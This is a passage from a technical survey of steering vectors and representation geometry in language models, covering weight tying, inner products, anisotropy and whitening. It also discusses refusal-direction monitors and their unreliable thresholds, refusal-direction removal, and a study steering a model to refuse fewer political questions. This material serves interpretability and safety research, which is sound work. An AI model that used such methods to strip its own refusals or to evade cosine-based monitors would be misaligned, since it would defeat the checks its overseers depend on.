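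The echo is relevant to a result that Lopardo and colleagues interpret as a drawback of tying. They trained a tuned lens, which applies a learned linear map (a "translator") to each layer's state before the usual projection, and measured how far its predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer, the distance was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits for the untied one. The gap was larger between the tied GPT-Neo and the untied Pythia (17 and 7 bits) and between the tied and untied Qwen3 models (25 and 12 bits). Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less effectively, though they acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

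The largest of these figures suggest another explanation, that the translators had not finished training. On the usual tuned-lens measure, a prediction that gave all of Qwen3's roughly 152,000 tokens the same probability would be at most 17.2 bits from any final prediction, so a translator that scores 25 bits is doing worse than a uniform guess. Translators usually start as the identity map, which produces the echo in a tied model. All the translators trained for the same number of steps, so part of the gap may reflect how long it takes to undo the echo, not how much information the state holds.

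How much of this carries over to steering vectors depends on how researchers compute them. If they take a difference in means at the last token of a chat prompt, and every prompt ends with the same formatting token, the input vectors cancel and contribute nothing directly to the direction. If they average over all positions instead, the layer-0 direction is the average input vector of one set's words minus that of the other's. Projecting it in a tied model will tend to list words that are more common in the first set, and some of that signal may persist for several layers. A list from harmful prompts could then contain words like "bomb" only because the prompts did. In an untied model, the same calculation would favour words that tend to follow the prompt words, which could seem just as relevant to the topic.

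This is an inference from the formulas. Lopardo and colleagues did not project any steering vectors, and none of the studies discussed so far compares token readings of the same steering vector in tied and untied versions of one model. The two OLMo-1B releases would allow a rough test, but their training data also differs, which is a confound.

### Which token vector to add

To make a model treat "king" as "queen", an experimenter can add the difference between the two words' input embeddings, $e_{\text{queen}} - e_{\text{king}}$, at layer 0 at the position of "king". The result is exactly $e_{\text{queen}}$, so the model processes the prompt as if it contained "queen", whether or not its weights are tied.

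At the end of the model, the relevant vector is the difference between unembedding rows, $\delta = u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$. Adding it to the normalised final state raises the logit of "queen" relative to "king" more than adding any other vector of the same length. In a tied model, $\delta$ equals the difference between embedding rows used at layer 0, but in an untied model the two can be nearly orthogonal, as the raw cosines suggest. An experimenter who takes rows from the wrong table may therefore add something close to a random direction.

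The row difference has side effects because it changes every logit whose row has a non-zero dot product with it. For example, a two-dimensional embedding space could contain four words: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "King" at (1, 1) and "Queen" at (2, 1). The row difference from male to female is (1, 0), and the row difference from lowercase to capitalized is (1, 1).

| Vector added | Change in "queen" over "king" | Change in "King" over "king" |
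|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the row difference | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

Adding the row difference for female also makes capital letters more likely. The vector (1, −1) changes only gender, although it points 45 degrees away from the row difference. It comes from multiplying the row difference by the inverse covariance of the four rows, which is whitening applied to the unembedding matrix.

### Logits survive a change of basis, angles do not

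The two vectors in the table differ because a direction that measures something in a state and a vector that one adds to a state are different kinds of object. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show why with a change of coordinates. Write $n$ for the normalised final state, take any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\beta$, and replace

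$$u_t \rightarrow A u_t + \beta, \qquad n \rightarrow A^{-\top} n$$

The new logit is

$$(A^{-\top} n) \cdot (A u_t + \beta) = n \cdot u_t + (A^{-\top} n) \cdot \beta$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the probabilities don't change. A row difference $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$, while a steering vector $v$, which is a difference between states, becomes $A^{-\top} v$. Their dot product stays the same, and so does the vector's effect on the gap between two logits. But the angle between two row differences, or between a row difference and a steering vector, generally changes.

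In the four-word example, the matrix $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ moves the rows to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. The cosine similarity between the female and capital-letter directions falls from 0.71 to 0, but the model's predictions don't change. The steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which is the row difference for female in the new coordinates. So whether steering with a plain row difference has the side effect depends on the coordinates.

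Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no non-zero conversion from measuring directions to steering vectors works the same way in all coordinates. The conversion requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. The usual practice of using the same list of numbers for both assumes the Euclidean inner product. Removing a refusal direction by orthogonal projection also assumes this inner product, because it uses the same vector to measure how much to remove and to do the subtraction.

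Weight tying limits how coordinates can be changed, because the same row $e_t$ serves as both input and output embedding. As an input it is a starting state and must become $A^{-\top} e_t$, but as an output it must become $A e_t$. The two agree for every token only if $A^\top A = I$, which makes $A$ a rotation or reflection and so preserves Euclidean angles. In an untied model, the final normalisation imposes a similar limit on the residual stream before it, because RMSNorm depends on Euclidean length. Coordinates can then be changed freely only in the last step, from the normalised state to the logits. None of this implies that angles track meaning, even where they are well defined.

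### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues look for an inner product that does track meaning. They propose that concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal under it. Gender and language are two such concepts, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$ be the row differences for $d$ independent concepts, collected as the columns of a matrix $G$, and let the inner product be $\delta^\top M \delta'$ for some matrix $M$. If the concepts are orthogonal and scaled to length 1, then

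$$G^\top M G = I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M^{-1} = G G^\top$$

The vector to add for concept $i$ is $M\delta_i$. Its dot product with another concept's row difference $\delta_j$ is $\delta_i^\top M \delta_j = 0$, so adding it changes concept $i$ but not concept $j$.

Nobody has a list of thousands of independent concepts from which to compute $G$. Park and colleagues avoid the need for one with an assumption about the vocabulary: for a token drawn at random, its score on one concept's steering vector is uncorrelated with its score on another's. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, shows little about whether it refers to a woman. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, the assumption is that

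$$G^\top M \Sigma M G = D^{-1}$$

for some diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. Since $MG = (G^\top)^{-1}$, this rearranges to $\Sigma = G D^{-1} G^\top$. Setting $D = I$ gives $\Sigma = M^{-1}$, and therefore

$$M = \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad v_i = \Sigma^{-1} \delta_i$$

Park and colleagues have no principled reason for choosing $D = I$. This hardly matters for steering, because a different $D$ changes only the vector's length, not its direction.

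The formula also has a simpler justification. Adding $v$ to the normalised state changes token $t$'s logit by $u_t \cdot v$. The variance of those changes over the vocabulary, with every token weighted equally, is $v^\top \Sigma v$. Among all vectors that widen a given logit gap by the same amount, a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives the smallest variance, so it disturbs the rest of the vocabulary least.

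### Does the choice of vector matter in practice?

Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, an untied model, with 27 concepts such as verb to past tense, country to capital and English to French. Most pairs of independent concepts had nearly orthogonal directions. Adding the whitened female direction to the final state after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word at moderate strength, and the logit plots show that the balance between "King" and "king" stayed roughly the same. These experiments show that the whitened vector works at the last layer, but not that it beats a plain row difference, because the steering tests did not include one.

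LLaMA-2 is also a poor model for distinguishing the Euclidean inner product from the whitened one. The Euclidean inner product already made most independent concepts nearly orthogonal there, with exceptions such as word frequency. Nguyen and Leng (2025) offer an explanation in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They computed steering vectors from activation differences in the 7B and 13B chat versions, weighting each difference by either its Euclidean or its whitened length, and got nearly the same directions. The singular values of the centred token table lay in a narrow range, so its covariance was close to a multiple of the identity matrix and whitening changed little.

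In Gemma-2B, which is tied, Park and colleagues instead found that Euclidean similarities did not capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product still did. They suggest that tying may be responsible, because it makes the origin of the output vectors meaningful. But their concept directions are differences between rows, so any shared offset cancels, and the origin alone can't explain the result. Gemma-2B also differs from the untied model in width, vocabulary size and training data. The comparison does show that Euclidean angles can be uninformative even when tying makes them well defined.

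Near-orthogonality is weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the pattern appears "practically everywhere", including places where it should not. Yao and colleagues cite two reasons from the critical literature: random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening alone can produce orthogonality. This objection applies less to the steering results, because they measure changes in the model's output.

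Those results concern logit differences, though, and a fixed gap between "King" and "king" doesn't stop both from losing probability to an unrelated word. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, make this criticism of the earlier work, which came from the same group. Their replacement weights tokens by the model's current prediction instead of equally. For a small step, the vector to add solves

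$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(u)\,\Delta n = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the measuring direction, $\varepsilon$ a small step size, and $\mathrm{Cov}_p(u)$ the covariance of the unembedding rows under the predicted probabilities $p$. The method, called dual steering, takes many such steps and recomputes the covariance each time. The path therefore differs from prompt to prompt, and no single vector is right for all of them. When the model is nearly certain of one token, the covariance is almost singular, so the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to keep the equation solvable.

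On Gemma-3-4B, the 2026 paper compared dual steering with simply adding $\beta$. In one example, the prompt ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the goal was to change "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Simple addition shifted much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it more directly between the verb forms. Across the paper's concepts, dual steering better preserved the unrelated part of the distribution. Simple addition did best when the direction was a difference between mean states, which fits the distinction between measuring and adding, since such a difference is already the kind of vector one adds to a state. Even then, the ranking of unrelated tokens could shift considerably. Both papers steered only at the final state, so neither shows which vector to add at an intermediate layer.

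### Steering by transforming the whole table

Instead of adding a vector, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, transform the output embeddings themselves. Their method, LM-Steer, learns one matrix $W$ and replaces each output vector $u_t$ with $(I + \varepsilon W)u_t$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. The new logit is

$$n \cdot (I + \varepsilon W)u_t = (n + \varepsilon W^\top n) \cdot u_t$$

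This is the same as adding $\varepsilon W^\top n$ to the final state, so the push depends on the context. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so changing it only on the output side also effectively unties the two.

A fixed vector $v$ added to the same state changes each token's logit by $u_t \cdot v$ on every prompt. Han and colleagues compare this to a soft blacklist, a list of words that the model should use more or less often regardless of context. Their blacklist baseline learns a separate offset for every token, so it is at least as flexible as any single vector. On GPT-2 Large, the probability of generating toxic text was 15.4 per cent with the blacklist and 8.9 per cent with LM-Steer. The blacklist produced positive continuations of negative prompts 26 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for LM-Steer. However, the blacklist's detoxified text was more fluent,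 with a perplexity of 18 compared with 28 for LM-Steer.

A vector added at this point in the model only applies its list of offsets. This makes its token list a nearly complete description of the vector, but it also limits what the vector can achieve.

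## How do anisotropy and rogue dimensions distort comparisons between directions?

Researchers mostly compare directions by cosine similarity, whether they are comparing two steering vectors, an activation and a refusal direction, or a vector and the rows of a token table. A cosine of 0.9 looks like strong agreement, but in some models two activations from unrelated text score that high. This tendency is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine similarity between the states of two randomly chosen words $x$ and $y$:

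$$A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos\big(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(y)\big)\right]$$

If states pointed evenly in all directions, $A_\ell$ would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in layer 12, the last.

Since the two words are independent draws, the average works out to

$$A_\ell = \left\| \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{h_\ell(x)}{\|h_\ell(x)\|}\right] \right\|^2$$

which is the squared length of the average state, after scaling every state to length 1. High anisotropy therefore means that the states share an offset from the origin.

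Suppose two activations are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). Their dot product is 100 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is 0.99, all of it from the third coordinate. If the model's average activation is (0, 0, 10), subtracting it leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. A large average can also hide a similarity. The cosine similarity between the activation (1, 0, 10) and the direction (1, 0, 0) is 0.10, but it rises to 1 when the average is subtracted from the activation.

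Subtracting the mean isn't enough if the large coordinate also varies. With third coordinates of 13 and 7, the centred vectors are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, −3), and their cosine is −0.9. They now look nearly opposite, again because of one coordinate. A coordinate that is large or variable enough to dominate the cosine like this is called a rogue dimension.

### Where the shared offset comes from

The oldest explanation of anisotropy is that training pushes the output rows of rare tokens in a shared direction. According to Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that these tokens end up pushing all representations away from the origin in one direction. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, traced this effect to a specific part of the gradient for rare tokens. Gating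 that part reduced the effect and improved the generated text.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, blame the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the output rows cancel:

$$\sum_t \Delta u_t = -\eta \left(\sum_t p_t - \sum_t y_t\right) n = 0$$

because the probabilities $p_t$ and the targets $y_t$ both sum to 1. The average row can't move. But most language models train with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradient size, called the second moment. This enlarges the tiny pushes on rare tokens relative to the large ones on common tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the average row drifts. Coupled Adam gives all tokens a common second moment. It improved the embeddings, and on large enough datasets it also improved the model's performance.

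Neither account explains anisotropy in models without rare tokens. Godey and colleagues found substantial anisotropy in models that read and write single characters or bytes, and in speech models, where the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block, larger vectors made attention focus more sharply on a few positions. During the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key in each attention head drifted along a common line, and attention grew sharper. They conclude that anisotropy is inherent to transformers, because transformers need sharp attention and a shared offset helps produce it.

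Calling anisotropy "inherent" is too strong, because two of the vision transformers in the same study, ViT and MiT, had little of it. Lopardo and colleagues report that Machina and Mercer (2024) found less anisotropy in the Pythia language models than in models with tied embeddings. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, measured substantial anisotropy in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has separate input and output tables like Pythia. They measured much less in Llama-2. Token embedding tables differ even more. Among six recent large models that Shravan examined, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a table about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. Anisotropy is common enough to check for, but its size in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

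Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, propose a feedback loop in training as a cause of anisotropy. For ten models, they found the few directions in which early activations varied most. Early in training, these directions often received at least ten times as much gradient per dimension as other directions. Some of this difference is expected, because a weight's gradient is the product of an error signal and an activation, so large activations produce large gradients. The loop is plausible, but the measurement doesn't show that it is the main cause.

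Bernas and colleagues also review evidence that anisotropy can be useful. In some experiments, models performed better when training preserved or increased it, and representations that form clusters fit poorly in a perfectly even space. Anisotropy is therefore a good reason to distrust raw cosines, but it is not necessarily a fault in the model.

### How few coordinates it takes

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

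$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Averaging a coordinate's term in the cosine over 500,000 random token pairs gives that coordinate's share of the anisotropy. They did this for four language models from 2018 and 2019, each with 768 coordinates, and for older word vectors. They then recomputed the cosines without the largest contributors and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new cosines explained.

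| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation explained without top one | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
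| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The last two columns are more worrying than the first three because they show that the order of the cosines changes as well as their size. A large constant coordinate would raise every cosine by about the same amount and leave their order alone. Removing a single coordinate from BERT's layer 11 leaves cosines that are almost unrelated to the originals.

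These coordinates were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Yet when Timkey and van Schijndel silenced the dominant coordinates late in GPT-2 or XLNet by setting their normalisation gain and bias to zero, the predictions hardly changed. Normalisation has already divided by the vector's overall size at that point, so the test measures a coordinate's direct contribution but not how much it shrinks the others.

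They recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made cosines between words agree better with human similarity ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had exceptionally high variance. The rogue dimensions had hidden much of the information about word meaning that earlier studies concluded was lost in the last layers.

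### Massive activations in newer models

More recent work uses the term massive activations for single entries that are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found some that were 100,000 times larger than other activations. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values barely depend on the input, and they draw attention toward the tokens that hold them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes the standard test of their function. Setting them to zero severely degrades the model, but replacing them with their average value does little harm, so the model depends on their size but not on their variation.

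This is consistent with the small effect of silencing coordinates in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened in the last four layers, where little attention computation remained to be affected, whereas massive activations influence attention in the middle layers.

Models without an explicit starting token also have these outliers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's state kept nearly the same direction across inputs and through later layers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to prevent the outliers by giving small models a protected channel used only for the output, but the outlier reappeared inside that channel. Changing the optimiser has worked better. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained without Adam that lacked the usual outliers.

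For steering, it matters which tokens have the outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes them as concentrated at a single position. If so, an experimenter who reads activations at the last token of a prompt can mostly ignore them. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found them in every token's representation in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with larger values in larger models. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, which affect a whole coordinate, but not everyone makes this distinction.

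Outlier dimensions at the last layer can also carry information about tokens. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they help the model predict frequent tokens, so a steering vector with a component along such a dimension would rank tokens partly by frequency.

### What cancels in a steering vector

Jorgensen and colleagues write an activation from a dataset with some property as

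$$h_i = \alpha_i f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the property, $\alpha_i$ its strength, $b$ the offset that all activations share, and $\varepsilon_i$ everything else. Averaging over the dataset gives roughly $\bar\alpha f + b$. Subtracting the average of a contrasting set removes $b$, so a difference in means is safe from the shared offset. A plain average is not. Mean-centring repairs it by subtracting the average activation on general text.

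Token lists show the difference. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's layer 29 activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then projected each average onto the vocabulary. The top five tokens were the same for all three: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction list with "humankind" and "humanity", and the sports list with "exhilar" and "victorious". Projection onto the vocabulary is linear (apart from the normalisation), so the uncentred lists mainly reflected $b$. At layer 40, "enchanted" ranked sixth in the uncentred fantasy list, below five words for size and fate.

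At layer 1, the uncentred sports vector had control characters and the string "InstoreAndOnline" among its top fifteen tokens, and the same strings were at the bottom of the other two lists. This pattern is typical of under-trained tokens. Centring removed the strings from all three lists at that layer, but some returned at the bottom of the centred science fiction list at layer 40.

Mean-centring also improved steering. For GPT-J, Jorgensen and colleagues built simple function vectors by averaging activations on worked examples of a task. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent, mostly through gains on naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring didn't help in some layers, and a layer's anisotropy didn't predict how much it would help.

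A difference in means can still include part of the offset if the offset's average differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose the first token of every prompt has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, the other tokens have 0, and the experimenter averages over all positions. Prompts of 10 tokens then average 100 in that coordinate, and prompts of 20 tokens average 50. The difference of 50 comes only from prompt length, and it could be much larger than every other entry in the vector. Leaving out the first token prevents this if the outliers occur only there.

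Unequal variance can distort the difference vector even when the prompts are perfectly matched. With $n$ prompts in each set, the sampling error in coordinate $i$ of the difference is about $\sigma_i\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma_i$ is that coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose each set has 100 prompts and the stream has 4,096 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 50 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the rogue coordinate is then about 7.1, almost as large as the combined error of about 9 in the other 4,095. Using more prompts would reduce both errors but wouldn't change their ratio.

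Tilt can also be systematic, when the direction between two means isn't the one that best separates the groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes sets of activations that overlap considerably along the difference in means, although a linear classifier can separate them fairly well along another direction. The two directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared difference-in-means vectors with those from logistic regression for two traits in two models. In three of the four cases the average cosine was between 0.94 and 0.99, and for honesty in Qwen it was 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. These are raw cosines, so a rogue coordinate shared by both vectors would inflate them.

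Centring also doesn't remove real differences between the sets. Xenos and colleagues built training sets in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics. From each concept's average they subtracted the mean of all the concept averages, a method that beat the plain difference in means in their other tests. With the skewed topics, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for about 72 per cent of its squared length, and its steering score fell by 46 per cent. Their method for removing variation shared with other concepts lowered the cosine to 0.071 and recovered most of the lost performance.

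### Cosines with a refusal direction, and between vectors

A common way to monitor a model is to take the cosine between its current state $h$ and a refusal direction $r$. Separating out the offset gives

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{b \cdot r + (h - b)\cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}$$

Because $b \cdot r$ is the same for every prompt, the neutral value of this cosine generally isn't zero. If $b$ is long, it also accounts for most of $\|h\|$ and shrinks the differences between prompts. In Kazei's experiment, the gap between the average cosines for refusals (0.36) and wrong answers (0.10) is informative, but neither average means much alone. A threshold from one layer or model may also fail in another.

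Comparisons between two steering vectors depend on the choice of baseline. Raw averages are the worst case because they include the shared offset $b$. If $b$ is three times as long as each of two unrelated concept directions, and all three are orthogonal, the two averages have a cosine of 0.9. Subtracting a baseline removes $b$ but can introduce a pattern of its own. Suppose that, apart from the offset, the averages for anger, joy and neutral text are $a$, $j$ and $c$, which are orthogonal and equally long. Subtracting the neutral average gives $a - c$ and $j - c$, with a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting the mean of all three gives anger and joy vectors with a cosine of −0.5. An author could therefore use the same activations to report that the two emotions are related or that they are opposed.

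Some papers correct for unequal variance as well. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares two directions with a whitened cosine:

$$\cos_w(v, w) = \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} w}{\sqrt{(v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v)(w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the layer's activations, with a small constant of 0.001 added to every variance. Its values fell from 0.47 at layer 0 to about zero at layer 9 and then to −0.23 at layer 30. The paper estimated each covariance from 600 prompts. Such an estimate has non-zero variance in at most 599 directions, while current models have residual streams with thousands. In all the other directions the only variance is the added constant, and its inverse is 1,000. Any part of the two vectors that lies there gets an enormous weight, so the result could depend heavily on the constant.

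### From a large coordinate to a token list

A coordinate can dominate cosines in the residual stream without dominating a token list, because the final normalisation multiplies it by a learned gain before the tokens are scored. For example, suppose the vector is $v = (1, 20)$, token A has the row (1, 0) and token B has the row (0, 0.2). Without gains, A scores 1 and B scores 4. If the gains are 1 and 0.05, the rogue coordinate shrinks from 20 to 1, B's score falls to 0.2, and A moves to the top. A gain above 1 would instead enlarge the coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel mention research that attributes much of the outlier problem to these scaling factors, so there is no reason to assume they are harmless.

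Token lists computed without the gain are the most vulnerable to this distortion. These include Wang and colleagues' list for the safety vector and the cosine rankings in Sinii and colleagues' bias-only paper. A researcher can check for distortion by setting the vector's few largest coordinates to zero and seeing whether the list changes.

### Centring, standardising and whitening

| Operation | Formula | Corrects | Can destroy |
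|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | $x - \mu$ | The shared offset | Any property that all the reference text has |
| Standardising | $(x_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ | Offset and unequal variance between coordinates | Real differences in strength between coordinates |
| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$ | Offset, unequal variance and correlations | The distinction between strong directions and faint ones |

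Centring is the mildest correction, but it depends on the reference text. If that text consists of harmful prompts, its mean contains the refusal component, and subtracting it would remove much of what researchers studying refusal are looking for. Centring is also suitable only for comparing activations, not for repairing them during a run, because deleting the offset would remove massive activations that the model relies on.

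Standardising works well when each rogue dimension is a single coordinate, as in the older models. If the excess variance lies along a direction spread over a hundred coordinates, each coordinate may look ordinary, and standardising may not correct the distortion. Mu and Viswanath's method, called all-but-the-top, removes the directions of greatest variance even when they don't line up with single coordinates. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, the method was sensitive to how many directions it removed, and the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa agreed poorly with human ratings after it was applied.

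Whitening has a theoretical advantage. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stretched the internal coordinates of an image classifier without changing its outputs, and found that stronger stretching changed cosines more and reshuffled more nearest neighbours. Whitened cosines don't have this problem. If every activation $x$ becomes $Ax$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

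$$(Av)^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Aw) = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} w$$

The result no longer depends on the coordinates, but it now depends on the data behind $\Sigma$. (The causal inner product also uses an inverse covariance, but that of the unembedding rows.)

The drawback of whitening is that it gives every direction the same variance, including those that hold mostly noise. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured this effect in image encoders. In CLIP ViT-L/14, roughly 95 of 768 directions carried most of the structure. Across the encoders tested, such leading directions made up 66 to 69 per cent of the vectors' size. After whitening, 95 equal directions out of 768 would account for only 12 per cent. For steering vectors, a whitened cosine may therefore mostly compare weak components that hardly affect the model.

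Word vectors retain meaningful structure after whitening. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, whitened word vectors and then searched for the rotation that made the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. The resulting axes had recognisable meanings. For example, "ferrari" scored highly on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. Similar axes appeared in seven languages. The method could not have found these axes from variance alone, because whitening makes the variance equal in every direction.

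It is also unclear whether whitening makes comparisons more accurate. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied it to ten tests of bias, which compare the average cosines between groups of words. In GPT-2, where the average cosine was 0.997, whitening changed whether the result was significant in five of the ten tests, and one effect size went from −0.01 to 1.55. In RoBERTa, where the average cosine was 0.954, only one test changed. One test also changed in GloVe, an older set of word vectors with an average cosine of 0.192. The choice of correction can therefore change a test's conclusion, and the degree of anisotropy alone doesn't predict when this will happen.

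### A refusal vector without rogue dimensions

At least one published refusal vector has no rogue dimensions. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) studied Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model that refuses many questions about Chinese politics. At layer 42, where the vector tracked refusal best, its ten largest coordinates held only 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude. If all 2,048 coordinates in the residual stream were equal, ten would hold 0.5 per cent. If they were random draws from a bell curve, the top ten would hold about 1.9 per cent of the summed absolute values, so the vector is about as evenly spread as random numbers.

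This is reassuring about that vector, but less so about ordinary differences in means. García-Ferrero and colleagues multiplied the difference by an inverse covariance:

$$\tilde v = (\Sigma_N + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_P - \mu_N)$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_N$ are the mean activations for refused and answered prompts, $\Sigma_N$ is the covariance for the answered prompts, and $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps the inverse stable. This step shrinks exactly the directions with the most variance, so a rogue coordinate in the original difference may have disappeared before they counted. They didn't report the same figure for the plain difference.

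They also wrongly take the even spread as evidence against the claim that a single direction controls refusal. One direction can have thousands of non-zero entries, and a rotation of the coordinates would reduce them to one.

Their steering results test the inverse covariance in practice. Without steering, the model refused 92 per cent of a set of sensitive political questions, and the aim was to lower that figure. "Weighted" vectors weight each prompt by how confidently the model refuses or answers it. The broader data adds mathematics, code and general conversation.

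| Training data and vector | Refusals without inverse covariance | Refusals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese topics, plain | 33% | 27% |
| Chinese topics, weighted | 55% | 47% |
| Broader data, plain | 59% | 67% |
| Broader data, weighted | 34% | 24% |

The correction helped in three of the four comparisons. In the best case, which used the weighted vector from the broader data, it also raised refusals of harmful requests from 84 to 99 per cent, the same level as the unsteered model. An automatic search chose the steering strength and number of layers separately for each vector, so some of these differences may come from those settings rather than the covariance.

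## How reliably do steering vectors work, and does behaviour single out one direction?

Papers that interpret a steering vector usually show that it works by averaging its effect over many prompts. That average can look good even if the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on a large minority of prompts. Other vectors may also produce the same behaviour, in which case the token list for any one of them may reflect features unrelated to that behaviour.

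### Variation from one input to the next

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect input by input. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. Each question had one answer that showed a trait and one that didn't. Tan and colleagues appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation at the answer token, and took the difference in means. They measured behaviour by the gap between the two answers' logits:

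$$m = z_+ - z_-$$

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to $m$ against strength, and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means the vector moves $m$ in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including some negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. In the least steerable datasets, the inputs often formed two clusters, sometimes with negative slopes in one.

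Some of this variation came from the answer format. The model was easier to steer when the trait-matching answer was "B" on questions about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was "A" on questions about knowing that it is a language model. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, which should cancel them out of the vector. The bias therefore probably arises when later layers combine the vector with the prompt, so inspecting the vector alone would not reveal it.

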